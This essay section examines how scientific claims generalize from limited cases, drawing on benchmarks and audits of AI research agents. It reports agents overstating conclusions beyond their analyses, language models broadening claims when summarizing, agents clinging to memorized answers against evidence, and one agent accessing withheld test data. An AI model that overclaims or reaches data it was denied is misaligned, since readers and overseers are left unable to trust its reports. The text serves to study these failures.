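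Measurements contain noise, so an apparent counterexample to a scientific law may be a measurement error. Such laws also can't be proved, only supported by more and better evidence. But a scientific law doesn't have to hold everywhere to be useful. Newton's law of gravitation fails to account for about 43 arcseconds per century of the turning of Mercury's orbit, and engineers still use it to steer spacecraft. A medical claim can also be useful despite exceptions, as long as people know roughly how common the exceptions are.

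The learning bound from earlier is more useful here, because researchers can often draw patients at random from a defined population, while nobody can sample evenly from all the whole numbers. If they fix one law in advance and it holds in all of 100 new random cases, the bound gives them 95% confidence that it fails in at most 3% of that population.

The guarantee covers only the population the researchers sampled, so Frege overestimated how safely physics can generalize. A law that holds at room temperature may fail in a furnace. New cases are also much harder to obtain than in mathematics. A computer can test a bound on another thousand graphs in seconds, but someone has to build another thousand solar cells before they can be tested. Researchers therefore often have few cases, gathered under conditions that were easy to produce, and want to draw conclusions about other conditions.

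### TxGraffiti on quantum circuits

*SCALAR* (Feeney, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct link between the graph conjectures and the sciences, a project that ran TxGraffiti on simulated quantum circuits. The circuits run the QAOA algorithm on the MaxCut problem, which is to split a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. Each layer of a circuit has two adjustable angles, γ and β, and an ordinary computer tunes them until the circuit finds good splits. Tuning is slow, so a rule that predicted the best angles from the graph would save a lot of work.

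The team made a table of 82 benchmark graphs with at most 20 vertices, listing each graph's invariants and the best angles found for it. Because the tuning introduces small numerical errors, they allowed a conjectured bound to fail on two to four of the graphs before discarding it.

Some of the bounds give almost no information. One is γ ≤ 22/7, which had to hold because the tuning only considered values of γ from 0 to π. Another, from a later table of graphs with 6 to 20 vertices, is γ ≤ n/4 + (8/13)√n. The right-hand side is about 3.01 for n = 6 but 3.38 for n = 7, which is already more than π, so the bound is informative for only one of the sizes in the table.

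The graphs that broke one of the bounds showed a more useful pattern. They all had the same values of four invariants: the number of vertices, the average number of neighbours, how often a vertex's neighbours are neighbours of each other, and the relative size of the largest independent set. They also had practically the same best angles. Feeney and colleagues then grouped all 82 graphs by these four values, which they call a fingerprint. Fourteen groups contained at least two graphs, and in 13 of them (92.9%) the best angles were nearly identical.

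Most of the seemingly strong support for the rule that the fingerprint determines the angles may be trivial. Many of the groups contain the same graph more than once with its vertices relabelled, and those copies must have the same best angles. Feeney and colleagues found only two groups in which they could confirm that structurally different graphs share their best angles.

The team next tested the rule on random graphs of four types. The paper gives the number of graphs as 1,000 in some places and 2,000 in others. With one-layer circuits, the share of groups with matching angles fell to 54.0%. In many of the failures, a graph in which every vertex has the same number of neighbours shared a fingerprint with one in which the numbers vary. When the team compared only graphs of the same type, adding the spread of the neighbour counts to the fingerprint raised the share from 60.9% to 96.6%.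 But the team measured this improvement on the same graphs that had led it to make the change.

The new graphs were more varied than the original ones, but they too had at most 20 vertices. The team also ran one circuit with 77 qubits (quantum bits), one for each vertex of a 77-vertex graph. They present this as demonstrating that the software can handle that size. A single run cannot show whether graphs with the same fingerprint still share their best angles.

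The rule mostly failed on deeper circuits, which are a harder test. Even with six invariants in the fingerprint, the share of groups with matching angles fell from 98.6% with one layer to 39.4% with two and 19.7% with five. Feeney and colleagues suggest that each added layer lets more distant parts of the graph influence one another, so averages over local features no longer determine the outcome. The same would probably happen to a rule fitted to any system whose parts interact over longer distances as it grows.

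### Good predictions without the right law

Just as a false formula in mathematics can fit every computed case, a scientific model can predict new cases very well and still be wrong about what produces them.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the planets' next positions. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then trained it further, on some examples, to predict the gravitational force on planets. This should have been easy if the model had learned something equivalent to Newton's mechanics.

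The force predictions were poor. To find out what law they followed, the team used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits given numbers, on five separate samples of solar systems. Each sample gave a different formula. In one, the force is proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses. Three of the five leave out the distance between the planet and its sun. As a check, the team ran the same search on a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and recovered Newton's law every time.

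Part of the failure may come from the data. A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, but the force on it is proportional to its mass. A model given only positions therefore has little information about the masses. This doesn't explain why a formula would leave out the distance, which can be calculated from the positions. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, so the strange results show that the force predictions followed no simple law, not that the transformer had learned a cosine law.

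The finding is about a model trained only on orbits. Language-model agents can write equations and choose experiments, and newer benchmarks test how accurate those equations are outside the data used to fit them. *Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) contains 80 simulated systems, including ecosystems, chemical reactions and networks. An agent runs experiments within a budget and then submits a model. The hidden tests use conditions outside the ordinary range, interventions such as holding one quantity fixed, and longer runs. For most systems, the submitted model passes if its error is below a tenth of the system's own variation, even on the hardest group of tests. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, while seven other language models solved between 17 and 24.

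One failure shows why agreement with the data can mislead. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash submitted a model of two populations, then revised it and reduced the error on its eight experiments by 76%. On the hidden tests, the error rose from 0.29 to 126. The revision had replaced a term that kept the second population, b, from growing too large. At the lowest feeding rate, the new rate of change was

−0.427b + 0.441b².

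When b is 0.5 this is about −0.10, so the population shrinks. When b is 2 it is about +0.91, so the population grows faster and faster. The population switches from shrinking to growing at b = 0.97, and none of the experiments at that feeding rate had gone above that value. One hidden test used a different feeding rate, for which the threshold was 1.8, and started at b = 7.3.

More data would often not have helped. In 268 of the agents' 490 failed attempts, they proposed the wrong form of law, even though the experiments they had already run gave enough data to fit the coefficients of the correct equations and pass the hidden tests.

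Passing the tests does not show that a law is the true one either. Of the 230 models that passed, 224 had different terms from the equations that generated the data, and 25 had a different number of hidden quantities. *ERBench* (2026), another equation-discovery benchmark, notes more generally that even data from outside the fitted range may not be enough to separate rival formulas. But testing outside the range does change which AI models look best. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 was the most accurate within the training range, while GPT-5 generalized better beyond it.

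A formula for real data must also make scientific sense. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gathered 118 problems from recent research for *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* In one, a model fits a law for how 11 crystals bend light, and the law is tested on three other materials. They measured each formula's fit on held-out data and scored it against a list of scientific requirements from the literature. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also more scientifically valid in only 53.6% of comparisons (counting ties as half), barely better than chance. One model's best-fitting formula for a nuclear physics problem included a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

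A correct formula can also come from memory. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that standard benchmarks often use famous equations that probably appeared in the training data. An agent that has memorized the answer may ignore the data it is given. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested this by changing the evidence so that a different answer became correct, but agents often kept the original one. Claude agents averaged 95% on ordinary accuracy but only 41% on a measure that required their answers to rest on the evidence. They responded more to reversed evidence when the researchers hid the gene names.

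### Conclusions wider than the evidence

Agents that write up their own research can claim more than their analysis supports. The best-known audit that separates the claims from the analysis is of Kosmos, an Edison Scientific system that takes a dataset and a broad question, then analyses data and reads papers for up to 12 hours. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that outside scientists checked 102 statements from three of the system's reports without seeing its code or the papers it cited.

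| Type of statement | Accurate | Count implied by the percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Based on data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Based on the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis of the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

Kosmos interprets its results in its synthesis statements, so they are closest to the general claims that interest readers most. The sample included only 19 of them, so the true rate could easily be 40% or 75%.

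A newer audit found a smaller gap. For *ScientistCrew*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) had two people check five papers written by AI agents. They found one error among 618 numbers, and five of the 178 sentences that made claims went beyond the study. One paper tested only logistic regression, but its abstract said that label noise lowers the accuracy of "linear classifiers", a claim that has the form of a conjecture based on a single case.

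In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a related fault they call *claim drift*, a mismatch between a claim and its sources, code or experiments. It affected 3.6% to 16.7% of claims in their own system, depending on the task and the type of mismatch, and the rates were higher in the three systems they used for comparison.

Sometimes readers can see where an AI agent generalizes from too few cases. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) asked researchers to review AI agents' work on the topics of two papers they had written. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy" and gave the agent's paper the lowest score. The other agent's paper got a 2 out of 6.

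Language models can also broaden a careful claim when they summarize it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes: dropping a quantity ("75% of patients" becomes "patients"), moving from the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, while the Claude models rarely did. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the model summaries as in human experts' summaries of the same medical articles.

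Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds that they would broaden a conclusion. Making their output less random greatly reduced the problem. The study compared the conclusions with the original text and did not judge whether the evidence would have justified a broader claim, so some of the broadened conclusions may be true. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

In the follow-up *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people and two newer models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, to rate how widely statements such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" apply and how credible they are. Laypeople gave higher ratings than most scientists did, and the models gave higher ratings still.

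People also generalize from small cases. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in papers that evaluate AI generalize from the models tested to AI as a whole, so the scientific writing that models learn from contains many examples of this habit.

### Reasons to trust some of these claims

None of this means that laws found by AI are usually wrong. For 46 of the problems that Huang and colleagues collected, none of the 14 models could reproduce the best published formula from memory. GPT-6 found a formula that fitted the held-out data better than the published one on 59% of these problems, but on only 36% of the 11 problems whose formula every model knew, a pattern that memory cannot explain. As Huang and colleagues say, a better fit doesn't show that a formula describes the right mechanism, but for many purposes people need a formula that makes good predictions for new materials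 or conditions.

Kosmos also found a simple regularity that people had not reported, in data from researchers who made perovskite solar cells under controlled temperature, humidity and solvent vapour. Among 23 working devices, the short-circuit current (the current a cell delivers when nothing resists it) fell linearly as the solvent vapour pressure during one manufacturing step rose. Mitchener and colleagues write that the researchers later validated this finding independently.

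The validation appears weaker than it sounds. The researchers' plot shows their own straight-line fit to a subset of devices, and nothing indicates that they built new ones. Their fit does rule out a coding error by Kosmos or a result that depends on one odd analysis. A new batch of cells, including some made at higher vapour pressures, would test whether the relation is real and how far the line continues. The relation cannot stay linear indefinitely, because the current would eventually fall below zero.

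### What to ask of a general claim

Anyone reporting an AI claim in the empirical sciences should say what range it was tested over, naming the objects, sizes and conditions, and what was left out. Nguyen and Bagci made their system list the broader classes that a study had not tested, such as other linear classifiers, and check every sentence against the list. On the five papers in their audit, the automated check then caught four of the five overreaching sentences instead of three. They had written the new rules after seeing those errors, so the improvement may not carry over fully to other papers. A reader can also make such a list by hand.

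The number of formulas tried matters as much here as in mathematics, but papers report it less often than they report how well the chosen formula fits. Suppose an agent compares 100 pairs of unrelated quantities, measured on 23 devices. About five pairs will have a correlation above 0.41 or below −0.41, which is enough to pass the usual 5% test. If the agent then measures those five pairs on 23 new devices, the expected number that pass again is 0.25, or about 0.13 if the correlation must also have the same direction. Kosmos runs 166 data analyses in an average project, so an unexpected trend from one of them needs a second test on new data.

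A second test works only if the new cases played no part in the search, which even careful teams can easily get wrong. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets scientists steer an AI's research. The team withheld test data from its agents but found that, in one project, an agent had got access to it while developing a model. They went back to a state saved before the problem, closed the gap and repeated the work. The held-back cases should also be larger or more extreme than the ones that suggested the law, if the law is supposed to apply there. Random cases from the original range would not have revealed the runaway term in DeepSeek's population model.

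It also matters who tried to refute a claim, and how hard they tried. The mathematicians who proposed the first knot conjecture refuted it themselves, using knots they had built for the purpose. AI can help people test claims. Queen and colleagues inserted errors into research records and asked people to find them. The proportion of reported findings that matched the inserted errors was nine times as high among people who could question an AI auditor about the full record as among people who had only the paper and the code.

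Finally, a reader should ask what mechanism is supposed to produce the pattern, because a mechanism predicts where the pattern should stop and where else it should appear. Ji and colleagues tested the second kind of prediction. They built pairs of simulated systems that shared one mechanism but otherwise had different equations. Agents that started with a correct model of the first system solved the second in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without one. When the researchers replaced the shared mechanism with another, agents with a correct model of the first system had no clear advantage, succeeding in 2 of 42 attempts compared with 1 of 64 for the others.
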